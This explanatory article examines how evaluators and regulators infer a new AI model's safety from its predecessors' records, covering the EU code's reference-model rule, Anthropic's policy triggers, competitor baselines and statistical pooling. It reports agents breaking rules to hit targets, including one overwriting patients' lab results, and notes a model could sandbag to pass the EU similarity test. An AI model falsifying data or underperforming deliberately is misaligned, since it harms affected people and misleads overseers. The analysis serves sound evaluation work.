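# How evaluators form beliefs about a new AI model from its predecessors' track records

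## What does it mean to judge a new AI model by its predecessors?

Judging an AI model by its predecessors means using earlier models' test results and usage history as evidence about how a new one will behave. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, release new models several times a year, and an evaluator has to decide whether each one is safe enough to use. The evaluator may be the developer's own safety team, an outside tester or a regulator. Evaluators have a limited set of tests and little time with the new model, but they have far more evidence about older models, from years of testing and everyday use.

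In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe the same habit among engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Showing by tests alone that such a system almost never fails can take more tests than anyone can run, so assessors turn to their experience with similar systems that worked. But it is hard to show, especially for software, that two systems are similar enough for experience with one to be good evidence about the other.

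A predecessor here is any earlier model whose results evaluators use as evidence about a new one, even if the new model wasn't built from it. A competitor's model can therefore be a predecessor.

### Models, versions and families

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text or actions. People usually use the weights together with instructions, tools such as a web browser or a command line, and safeguards such as filters that block certain requests. A change to any of these makes a different version. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the European Union's voluntary code for developers: one model may have many versions, which differ in their further training, tools or safeguards, and a comparison between models is always between single versions.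 A model family is a looser grouping, a line of models that one developer sells under one name, such as GPT or Grok.

A model's name and legal category are poor guides to how much it has changed. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance, explains that a model legally remains the same however its original developer changes it after the large pre-training run (the long first phase of training). Only an outside company that modifies the model using more than a third of the original computing power becomes the provider of a new one. The rule determines who owes which legal duties, and a model that counts as the same under it may still behave differently than before.

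Much can change between one model and the next. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the computing power used in training, the architecture, the quality of the data and the training setup, and argues that anyone forecasting the next model's capabilities has to track all of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds changes that can come later, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), fresh data, combination with other models and wider access to tools. It also points out that an organisation building its product on another company's model may receive an update without notice. In that case, the evaluator does not know there is a new version to judge.

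### Capability, propensity and track record

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone makes it try, and its propensities are what it tends to do in given conditions. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to guide somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains, so it has the capability without the propensity. An earlier model may have done no harm because it had no tendency to, or because it couldn't. New models are usually more capable than old ones, so a clean record stops being a good guide to later models sooner if it reflects inability rather than a lack of tendency.

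The phrase "in given conditions" also matters. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent (a model that acts through tools) has a performance target that conflicts with a rule. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but the database holds only 30. To meet the target, one model overwrote the lab results of 25 other patients. Two of the scenarios involve almost identical work, checking whether experimental data pass a statistical threshold and then writing a report. Models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. The same models did both tasks, so their record on either one would have been a very poor guide to their behavior on the other.

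Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise a related worry about the many safety tests that describe a situation to a bare model and ask what it would do. They argue that the answers are unlikely to represent the behaviour of an agent built on that model, because the agent gets long, messy inputs and can take many more actions. They concede that the question is empirically open.

A track record is what an evaluator knows about a model's behaviour from tests and from use after release. It applies to the conditions in which the model ran. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives a simple example. If a driverless car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as it keeps driving in the same operating domain.

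A safety case connects the track record to a conclusion. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and the arguments that link the two. When the evidence concerns an older model, the conclusion depends mostly on the arguments for applying that evidence to the new one.

### Three uses of the older record

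An evaluator can form an initial belief about a new model from its predecessors' record, then revise it after testing the new model. The evaluator can also use that record to justify running fewer tests. Samwald and colleagues, for example, say developers need not repeat a model's earlier risk assessments where these are "still appropriate". A third approach is to use the old model as a baseline and require only that the new one do no worse.

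A new model can misbehave much more often than its predecessor. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, judged by a panel of AI models, GPT-5.1 misbehaved in 6.3% of runs and its successor GPT-5.5 in 21.2%. Suppose an evaluator knows only GPT-5.1's rate and will release a model only if it misbehaves in fewer than 10% of runs. The evaluator has time for 20 runs of GPT-5.5, which would misbehave in about 4 of them.

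- **Starting belief.** Suppose the evaluator counts the old runs at full value, as if the new model had made them, which statisticians call pooling. That makes 9 failures in 100 runs, or 9%. The model goes out.
- **Fewer tests.** The old rate was under the limit, so the evaluator does 5 runs instead of 20. The chance that all 5 come out clean is about 29%, and then the model goes out. Otherwise a failure turns up and the full testing goes ahead after all.
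- **Yardstick.** Four failures in 20 is 20%, three times the old rate. The model stays in.

Only the yardstick gives the right answer here, but it is easy to find a pair of models for which it gives the wrong one. Gemini 3.0 Pro misbehaved in 55.6% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8%. The drop may be noise, but on these figures the newer model passes a "no worse than the last one" test even though it misbehaves more than four times as often as the hypothetical limit allows.

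Even for the GPT pair, the result depends on who carries the burden of proof. Lee and colleagues include two wordings among their templates. The stricter one requires the developer to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any worsening stays within a set margin. The looser one requires only that there be no statistically significant degradation. If the two models were really equal, a gap at least as large as the one between 4 in 20 and 5 in 80 would still appear about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off for significance. The new model therefore passes the looser wording, which is easier to pass with fewer tests.

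Littlewood and colleagues worked out the mathematics of replacing one critical system with another. They found that an evaluator who uses the old system's reliability estimate as the prior, the belief held before testing, can be too optimistic about the new system, even when certain that it is at least as reliable as the old one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 10 uses. The new one is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise fails once in 100 uses, so it is never worse. It then passes 100 tests in a row. An evaluator who starts from the old system's odds would put the expected failure rate at about 3 in a million, since a system that fails once in 10 uses would almost never pass 100 tests. The correct figure is about 3 in a thousand. Testing takes longer to expose a mildly unreliable system than a very unreliable one,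 so an improvement can leave behind the faults that are hardest to find.

An evaluator who is confident, but not certain, that a new system is no worse than its predecessor may still have to expect a much higher failure rate from it. Let *p* be the old system's known failure rate and *c* the evaluator's confidence that the new system's rate is no higher. Littlewood and colleagues show that, with no other information, the new system's expected failure rate can be as high as 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*. If the old system fails once in a thousand uses and the evaluator is 90% confident, this is about 10%. The bound is that high because there is a 10% chance that the evaluator is wrong, and in that case the new system could fail every time. This is deliberately pessimistic, and successful tests of the new system would lower the bound.

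### Two inductive arguments and what they assume

Lee and colleagues give two examples of inductive reasoning, from observed cases to a general conclusion, that a safety case might use. The first is that the latest version of a language model is safe because it scores at least as well on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests) as the two previous versions, which have been in safe production use for over a year. The second is that a new language model is safe and acceptable because it scores at least as well on safety benchmarks as widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

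They offer these as illustrations, and warn that confidence in any such inference depends on how representative the test conditions are. Neither conclusion follows from the scores alone. The update argument needs at least four more premises:

1. The earlier versions really were safe in use. A year without known incidents means little if nobody was looking for them.
2. The new version will work in similar conditions, with similar users, tasks and tools, and under similar oversight, meaning the monitoring and restrictions that people apply to a model while it is in use.
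3. The benchmarks measure whatever kept the earlier versions safe. If staff checked every output, or if the old models were too weak to do damage, equal scores are beside the point.
4. No change between versions has opened a new way to fail that the benchmarks miss.

The last is probably the hardest to defend. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that no method could predict whether or when a model would become able to cause harm in a way its evaluators had not thought of. They considered the problem more manageable for human misuse, where evaluators can at least try to anticipate what people will attempt, than for harm from autonomous systems.

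For the rival argument, the evaluator needs all four premises to hold for another developer's models, and the first is already doubtful. Wide use shows that people find a product useful and that no disaster has forced it off the market, but not that anyone has established its safety. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related methods and found that comparative claims often rest on a baseline whose safety status nobody has defined. The argument also requires the two models to have comparable safeguards. If the rival's scores come from a finished product with its filters switched on, the new model needs equivalent filters when it reaches users. If the rival's developer monitors for misuse and cuts off offenders, the new model's developer must do the same.

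The one advantage of the update argument is that versions from the same developer probably share much of their data and training method, which is some reason to expect untested behaviour to carry over as well. There is no such reason with a newcomer that has the same scores as ChatGPT, so evaluators have only the benchmarks to go on. But the rate of misbehaviour more than tripled from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, even though both came from the same developer.

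Lee and colleagues treat reasoning by analogy separately. Their example is a diagnostic tool that has the same architecture and data checks as one hospitals have used safely for two years, and differs only in its interface. Here the appeal to similarity is explicit, and they caution that such analogies weaken as systems diverge. The update argument also relies on similarity, but only implicitly, since the year of safe use would add nothing if the new version's own scores were enough to show that it is safe.

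Earlier models' records are evidence about a new model only if it is similar enough to them. Samwald and colleagues define a "similar model" as one assumed to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", affordances being roughly what a model's tools and surroundings let it do. Those are the right things to compare, but the evaluator is trying to find out the new model's propensities, so assuming they are similar would be circular. The evaluator has to judge similarity from something easier to see, such as a shared training method, similar scores or a family name, and models that are alike in any of these ways can still behave differently. The economist Philippe Jehiel has a theory of people who group cases in this way, know only the average behaviour within each group, and expect that average from every member.

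## Where do developers and regulators rely on earlier models?

The European Union's code of practice, by Samwald and colleagues, sets out when a new AI model is similar enough to an earlier one for developers to skip some work on it. The new model must be "similarly safe or safer" than the earlier one, the safe reference model. Developers that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, which contains this rule, and Meta is not listed.

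Developers apply the rule to one risk at a time. Every signatory to the safety chapter has to assess at least four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber-attacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. A new model might therefore count as similarly safe with respect to manipulation but not cyber-attacks.

### Which models can serve as the reference

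An earlier model can be the reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. Failing that, its developer must have completed a full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about it, including its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
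3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

Samwald and colleagues assume that developers know enough about their own models, and about any other model for which they have everything a full assessment would need, including the weights. That would be hard to claim for a rival's closed product, so the argument that a new model is safe because it scores as well as ChatGPT would probably fail by this standard.

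A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment. This exemption matters less over time because a new model must be roughly no more capable than its reference. The exemption now mostly helps small or specialised models.

### What the new model has to show

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. After looking for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
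2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has grown.

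The benchmark condition excludes most new flagship models, since developers usually release one because it scores higher than the last. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describes the case the rule is meant for. A developer trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small models in Anthropic's Claude family, and releases them together. If it can show that Opus is safe and it puts similar safeguards on the other two, it can put most of its effort into Opus. This inference is much safer than one from an old model to a more capable successor, because Opus, the reference model, is larger and can probably do whatever Haiku can.

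The benchmark condition is hard to apply even when the new model is no more capable than its reference. If the two are exactly equal, luck alone would put the new model ahead on about half of the benchmarks, and with ten independent benchmarks the chance that it never comes out ahead is about 1 in 1,000. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as a negligible margin, which Samwald and colleagues do not define. They also ask developers to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, which seems to mean that the new model should score clearly lower. It isn't obvious how to apply both margins at once.

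Low scores also count in a model's favour, so a model that deliberately underperformed would look safer than it is. Samwald and colleagues require developers to use test methods that reduce this risk.

The condition about known differences covers propensities, but only if someone has measured them. A jump in misbehaviour like the one from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in Li and colleagues' scenarios might not show up on a lightweight capability benchmark. The developer would learn of it only from a test that gave the model a reason to break a rule.

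### Which checks the developer can skip

A developer whose model qualifies no longer has to do four things:

- have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release;
- give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards;
- send the AI Office an updated report every six months, a duty that otherwise applies to its most capable models (the new model must qualify for every risk the developer has identified);
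- publish a summary of its report on the model.

This leaves the developer with more to do than Campos suggests when he speaks of "very few specific things to do" on the smaller models. The developer still has to look for risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model in use and report serious incidents. It also has the extra task of explaining to the AI Office how the two models meet the conditions.

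All four exemptions reduce what outsiders can see. When a developer decides that its new model is similar enough to an earlier one, that decision excludes many of the people who might have shown it to be wrong. The AI Office receives the written justification and can still object, but it would be judging a comparison that the developer designed and ran.

A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks were never acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped, and people may have moved on to a newer model by then. But Samwald and colleagues have a separate rule that the developer must update its report on the new model within a reasonable time if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model gives the developer good reason to doubt its earlier judgment.

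An earlier model's record can add to a developer's work as well as reduce it. When developers list a new model's risks, they must consider information about similar models. If people use similar models with certain tools, developers must test the new model with equivalent tools unless they can rule out such use. When they set a safety margin, they must also consider how accurate similar past assessments were. A developer that has repeatedly underestimated its models would presumably need a wider margin.

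### When the law sees no new model

Developers do not need a reference model if the law treats the new release as a version of the old one. They may then reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. The Commission changed the legal definition of a model in developers' favour when it finalised its guidelines. According to Orrick's comparison of the two versions, a developer that modified its own model, for example by fine-tuning it, could create a new one under the draft, but the final version rules this out.

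How much this matters depends on what counts as "still appropriate". Samwald and colleagues list further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use among the changes that can undermine an earlier assessment. If a deliberate change undermines the assessment, the developer must complete a new one before releasing the change. But the developer has to notice that the change is material, and the amount of extra training is a poor guide. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that some institutions have fine-tuned openly available models on fairly small datasets and quickly seen a material effect on capabilities.

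The code leaves much of the procedure to the companies. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for the safety frameworks that signatories must write, with a section on similarly safe or safer models. The code's glossary still doesn't define terms such as "light-weight" and "material", so two developers could apply the same conditions quite differently.

### When Anthropic redoes its analysis

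Companies also have their own policies, and Anthropic's used to include a numerical threshold. From October 2024, it called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling both would reach the fourfold threshold.

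The time limit was previously three months. In the history of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the shorter interval pushed its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

The current version, in force since July 2026, has no numerical trigger. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of a newly released model only if it judges that model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model it uses internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of judging that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

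A model that meets neither test could be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Each report covers models available on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could be left out until the next report six months later. Anthropic still publishes a system card, a document describing a model and its test results, with each new release. The Risk Report adds a fuller account of how the model's capabilities, its propensities and the company's safeguards combine into an overall level of risk.

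Small improvements can also add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic treats a 30% gain as significant and each new model is 10% more capable than the last. If Anthropic has analysed only the first model, the third successor is about 33% ahead of it and triggers a new analysis. But an analysis in a system card also counts, so if every card contains one, the baseline moves up with each release and no model is more than 10% ahead of it. This is harmless if Anthropic assesses each model's risks afresh. If it mainly argues in each card that little has changed since the last, many small changes could accumulate without anyone assessing their combined effect.

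Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". Its *Risk Report*, the first under the new policy, therefore assesses the catastrophic risk from the company's AI systems as a whole. The policy still requires evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour. Without that evidence, a single verdict on a group could hide one model that behaves much worse than the rest.

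### The argument behind the capability trigger

The rule for public releases relies on an argument from earlier models, although Anthropic does not set it out as one. Its steps would be roughly these:

1. Anthropic has published an analysis of an older model's risks.
2. The new model is not significantly more capable than the older one.
3. A model that is not significantly more capable does not pose significantly greater risks.
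4. Therefore the published analysis will do for the new model until the next Risk Report.

Anthropic can check the second premise by testing the new model's capabilities, but those tests cannot establish the third, which is a general claim about how risk depends on capability.

The third premise is plausible when the older model was safe because it was incapable. If that model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, a new one with the same abilities can't either. The premise is much weaker when the older model could have done harm but tended not to, because two equally capable models can have different propensities. It also assumes that the new model's safeguards are as good as the older model's.

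Anthropic expects that arguments based on a model's inability to do harm will become less useful. Its recommendations for the industry suggest that a developer's case that an AI system won't commit sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add other support, such as monitoring and evidence that their models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. A trigger based only on capability becomes less suitable as developers rely more on this other support.

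The trigger for internal models covers part of this gap. It concerns risk, so a worse propensity can set it off even if the model is no more capable. Anthropic probably uses most of its public models internally too, so the trigger would also apply to them. But someone at the company still has to find the change and judge it significant.

### Competitors as the baseline

Some companies also compare their models with competitors' models. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose safety frameworks include this comparison. A company might decide to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

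The company argues that its model adds little to the danger that another model already poses, which could be true even if both are dangerous. Under the reference-model rule, by contrast, a developer infers that its model is safe from the fact that a similar one was. Samwald and colleagues accept a version of the company's argument for the theft of model weights. Their security rules do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

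Each company can justify its safeguards by citing its competitors'. If two companies both match the weaker one's safeguards, neither has a reason to improve, and a lapse by either can lower the standard for both. Anthropic partly guards against this by committing to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. It also requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

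The European AI Office is also wary of such clauses. In July 2026, it told signatories that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

### What relying on earlier models saves

The main argument for relying on earlier models is that good evaluations take time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks and evaluation methods. One team evaluating Opus, Sonnet and Haiku one after another would need at least 60, or about three months. If the team concentrated on Opus, it could test that model's capabilities more thoroughly. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval between assessments supports this, since assessing more often apparently left less time to be thorough.

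Comparison with an older model can also make results easier to interpret. An evaluator may not know what a 70% score on a cyber-attack benchmark means in practice. If an older model scored 70% on the same test and years of use brought no serious attacks, that record helps show what the score means. This works only if the evaluator gives both models the same test under the same conditions. Anthropic noted in 2024 that its most accurate tests change frequently, so evaluators often have to run the older model again instead of copying its published score, which requires keeping that model available.

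An older model's record is least informative about what is new in its successor. Campos gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. Early language models lacked it, and he describes its arrival as unpredictable. Once models had it, users could teach them things absent from their training, which gave attackers new possibilities. An evaluator who compared such a model with its predecessor on the old tests could have missed the change.

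Less testing is easiest to justify for Haiku and Sonnet, where the developer has just studied a stronger model in depth and any new ability would probably show up there first. A developer has little reason to test the next Opus less, though it can still use the old model's results to decide what to test.

### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

American regulators have long used a similar rule for medical devices. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell a new device once the Food and Drug Administration agrees that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

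Under this route, devices sold before Congress extended the law in 1976 can serve as predicates, much as AI models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment.

A device that enters the market through 510(k) can become the predicate for the next one. After many rounds, a device may differ a lot from the original, even though each manufacturer showed that its device was close to the previous one. The European code seems to prevent this for AI, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment has not completed it and so should not qualify as a reference. Samwald and colleagues do not spell this out, however, and a developer might argue that a permitted exemption counts as completion.

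The two systems also differ in what happens when the older product turns out to be faulty. A manufacturer's recall of a predicate does not automatically cancel the clearance of devices that relied on it. Under the European code, a developer whose reference model loses its status has to find another or do the work it had skipped.

The comparison with AI has limits. A device such as an infusion pump has a narrow purpose, so a regulator can infer a lot about how people will use a new one from the fact that it has the "same intended use" as an earlier one. The regulator can infer little from this about a general-purpose model, because the same customer may use it both to write letters and to run software. Engineers can also usually trace what a change to a pump will do, whereas further training alters a model's weights in ways that are much harder to interpret.

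AI developers have less need than medical device regulators to judge a new product by its resemblance to earlier ones, at least for faults that show up in tests. A developer can run the same test on an old and a new model thousands of times within days. An implant may take years to fail in a patient, so a regulator who waited for direct evidence would keep useful devices off the market.

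## How much should the record of earlier models count?

The weight of the old record should depend on how much models differ from one another and how many times the evaluator has tested the new one. Tests of old models would be as informative as tests of the new one if all models misbehaved at the same rate, and useless if their rates were unrelated. Real models are somewhere in between, and statisticians have a standard method for such cases.

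A guide from Stan, a statistical software project, describes three ways to combine results from pass-or-fail tests. Under complete pooling, the evaluator treats all the models as one and adds up their results. Under no pooling, the evaluator treats the models as unrelated and looks only at the new model's results. Under partial pooling, the evaluator estimates how similar the models are and gives the old results more weight the more similar they seem.

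According to *Hierarchical models*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, treating all groups as identical (complete pooling) hides real differences between them, while estimating each group separately (no pooling) gives unreliable estimates for any group with only a few observations. Evaluators usually have only a few observations of a new AI model.

A well-known example of partial pooling comes from cancer research. Statisticians wanted to interpret an experiment on laboratory rats using the number of rats that had developed tumours in each of 70 earlier experiments. An evaluator with a new AI model has much the same problem, with models in place of experiments and test runs in place of rats, but usually has far fewer than 70 predecessors. Teaching code from Carnegie Mellon University works through the rat example.

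### Exchangeability

The simplest form of partial pooling assumes that the models are exchangeable. According to the online notes *Hierarchical Models*, failure rates are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution does not depend on how the models are numbered. If somebody swapped the labels on two models before testing, the evaluator would not change any prediction. The evaluator may well expect the models to differ, but has no reason beforehand to rank them.

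The order of earlier AI models often matters when predicting how a new one will perform. Suppose three successive models failed 8%, 4% and 2% of their tests. An evaluator who ignores the order will expect the next model to fail about 4.7% of the time, the average of the three, while one who thinks the rate will keep halving will expect 1%. An evaluator might also have reason to expect the new model to do worse, for instance because it has more tools.

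Bernardo, a statistician at the University of Valencia, describes a weaker assumption called partial exchangeability, which suits experiments that are related but not interchangeable. An evaluator could treat one developer's models as exchangeable with each other but not with a rival's. The evaluator could also fit the downward trend and treat the models' departures from it as exchangeable, though a trend fitted to three points is not much better than a guess.

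### A worked example

The usual formula for pass-or-fail tests assumes that failure rates vary between models according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The evaluator needs two numbers from the predecessors. One is their average failure rate, μ. The other is the strength of their record, *m*, which is the number of tests of the new model that the record is worth. If the new model then fails *x* of *n* tests, the estimate of its failure rate is

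(*m*μ + *x*) / (*m* + *n*)

This is the same as pretending to have already tested the new model *m* times and seen *m*μ failures.

Suppose the predecessors failed 100 of 5,000 tests, or 2%, and the new model fails 6 of 100. If *m* is 50, the old record counts as 50 tests with one failure, and the estimated failure rate is 7 in 150.

| Method | What the 5,000 old tests count as | Estimated failure rate |
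|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 5,000 tests | 2.1% |
| Partial pooling | 50 tests | 4.7% |
| No pooling | nothing | 6.0% |

An evaluator who will release only a model that fails less than 3% of the time would release this one under complete pooling, because the 5,000 old tests outweigh the 100 new ones. But a model with a true failure rate of 2% would fail six or more of 100 tests less than 2% of the time, so the new results suggest that this model differs from its predecessors. Partial pooling gives only about a 16% chance that its true failure rate is below 3%.

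The choice of method matters less as the new model is tested more, but the complete pooling estimate takes a very long time to approach the model's own failure rate. If the new model fails 60 of 1,000 tests, partial pooling gives a failure rate of 5.8%, almost the same as the observed 6%, while complete pooling still gives 2.7%.

### Where the strength of the record comes from

The value of *m* depends on how much models differ. Under the beta distribution, the standard deviation of failure rates between models is

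√(μ(1 − μ) / (*m* + 1))

When μ is 2% and *m* is 50, the standard deviation of failure rates across models is about 2 percentage points. An evaluator who chooses *m* = 50 therefore assumes that models typically differ from the average by about that much, and that roughly one model in 20 has a failure rate above 6%. If the standard deviation were 5 points, *m* would be about 7 and the estimate for the new model would be 5.7%.

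Running more tests on the old models helps the evaluator estimate how much those models differ, but it does not raise *m*. If the true standard deviation is 2 points, even five million old tests should count as about 50 new ones.

If the evaluator has the right values for μ and *m*, then until the new model has taken *m* tests, the predecessors' average is typically a better guess at its rate than its own results are. After that, its own results are better. A weighted combination of the two has a smaller expected error than either alone.

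The evaluator has to estimate *m* from a handful of models. Suppose the 5,000 old tests came from five predecessors with 1,000 tests each, and they failed 3, 6, 13, 26 and 52 times. After allowing for chance variation within each model's tests, the spread implies an *m* of about 50. But five models are too few to show precisely how much models in general differ. A rough 95% range for *m* runs from 5 to 160, which puts the estimate for the new model between 5.8% and 3.6%, still well above the 2.1% from complete pooling. The range would be wider if the five shared data or training methods, because they would then amount to fewer than five independent examples.

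AI models may differ by much more than this. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, the share of runs with misbehavior ranged from 6% to 56% across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro. If those four were typical, *m* would be about 4, so an evaluator could learn as much from four runs of the new model as from the whole record of its predecessors.

### Which earlier models belong in the class?

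All of this assumes that the evaluator knows which predecessors to count. GPT-5.5 is both a GPT model and a leading commercial model, and these groups have different average track records. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and its estimated probability depends on the choice of class.

An evaluator who predicted GPT-5.5's rate of misbehaviour in the same scenarios from GPT-5.1's rate alone would have guessed about 15 points too low. Averaging the rates of GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models would have given an estimate 14 points too high.

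In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek (2007) argues that accounts that don't define probability as a frequency either face this difficulty as well or avoid it only by giving little guidance about what to believe. An evaluator who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which earlier models should inform those beliefs.

Statisticians treat part of the problem as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias here is the error from using models that differ from the new one, and variance is the error from having too few tests. Including a wider range of earlier models usually adds bias and reduces variance.

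Suppose that failure rates are around 2%, that models in the same family typically differ from each other by 1 percentage point, and that models from different developers typically differ by 2. An evaluator who predicts a new model's failure rate from 100 tests of a model in the same family will typically be off by about 1.7 points, counting both sampling error and the difference between the two models. With 5,000 tests spread over many developers' models, the typical error is about 2 points, almost all of it from differences between models, so the same-family record is better. But with only 25 tests from the same family, the typical error rises to about 3 points, and the broader record is better.

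Complete pooling can therefore be the best choice even when the groups differ. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) compares the three methods on a small data set about coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, in eight schools. The no-pooling method is bound to fit the data best because it gives each school its own estimate. But once the comparison includes a penalty for estimating eight numbers rather than one, complete pooling does better than no pooling at predicting new results.

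The penalty comes from Akaike's information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models. According to a University of Kent blog post, Cheng proposed in a 2009 law review article using this criterion to choose between reference classes. This would at least make the choice consistent, which matters when a developer could otherwise pick the class that makes its model look safest.

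*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An evaluator judging a single new model can use old data to find out which classes would have predicted past models best. But if the new model has an ability that no past model had, the old data cannot show whether that ability matters.

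For a safety decision, an estimate that is 2 points too low is also normally more dangerous than one that is 2 points too high, but the usual trade-off counts the two errors equally. If older models were too weak to do much harm, adding them to the class will lower the estimate, so an evaluator may reasonably prefer a narrower class than the one that minimises average error.

### What does a clean record prove?

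If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a model with failure rate *p* passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. At this confidence level, passing 100 tests rules out failure rates above about 3%, and passing 3,000 rules out rates above about 0.1%.

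Testing a new model is useful for finding common failures but nearly useless for finding rare disasters. A model that does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses has a 95% chance of passing 5,000 tests in a row. If people then use it a million times a day, they can expect ten disasters a day.

Driverless cars show how far a track record can fall short of the evidence needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, they would have shown only that the cars caused fewer than about one fatal event per 7 million miles. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) cites a rate of about one per 92 million miles for human drivers in the United States. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars match that rate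 would take roughly 275 million miles without a death.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. An evaluator who writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times has 3,000 prompts, but may learn little more from them than from the original 30. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) proposes replacing the independence assumption with a worst-case calculation that allows for dependence.

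The beta formula also has a weakness when records are clean. If the predecessors never failed, μ is zero, and the formula estimates the new model's failure rate as zero for as long as it keeps passing. A common fix, which goes back to Laplace, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After 5,000 clean tests, that gives a failure rate of 1 in 5,002. But evaluators have no particular reason to add one failure rather than a tenth of one, which would give a rate about ten times lower. When failures are rare, the estimate depends mostly on choices like this.

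### Worst-case estimates for a replacement

Evaluators can use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid making such choices arbitrarily. They state only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, consider every starting distribution consistent with those beliefs, and adopt the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others developed the method for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

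An evaluator is usually unsure of the old system's failure rate as well as of the improvement. Littlewood and colleagues therefore let α stand for the evaluator's doubt that the old rate is at most *p*, and again use *c* for the confidence that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure rate is

1 − (*c* − α)(1 − *p*)

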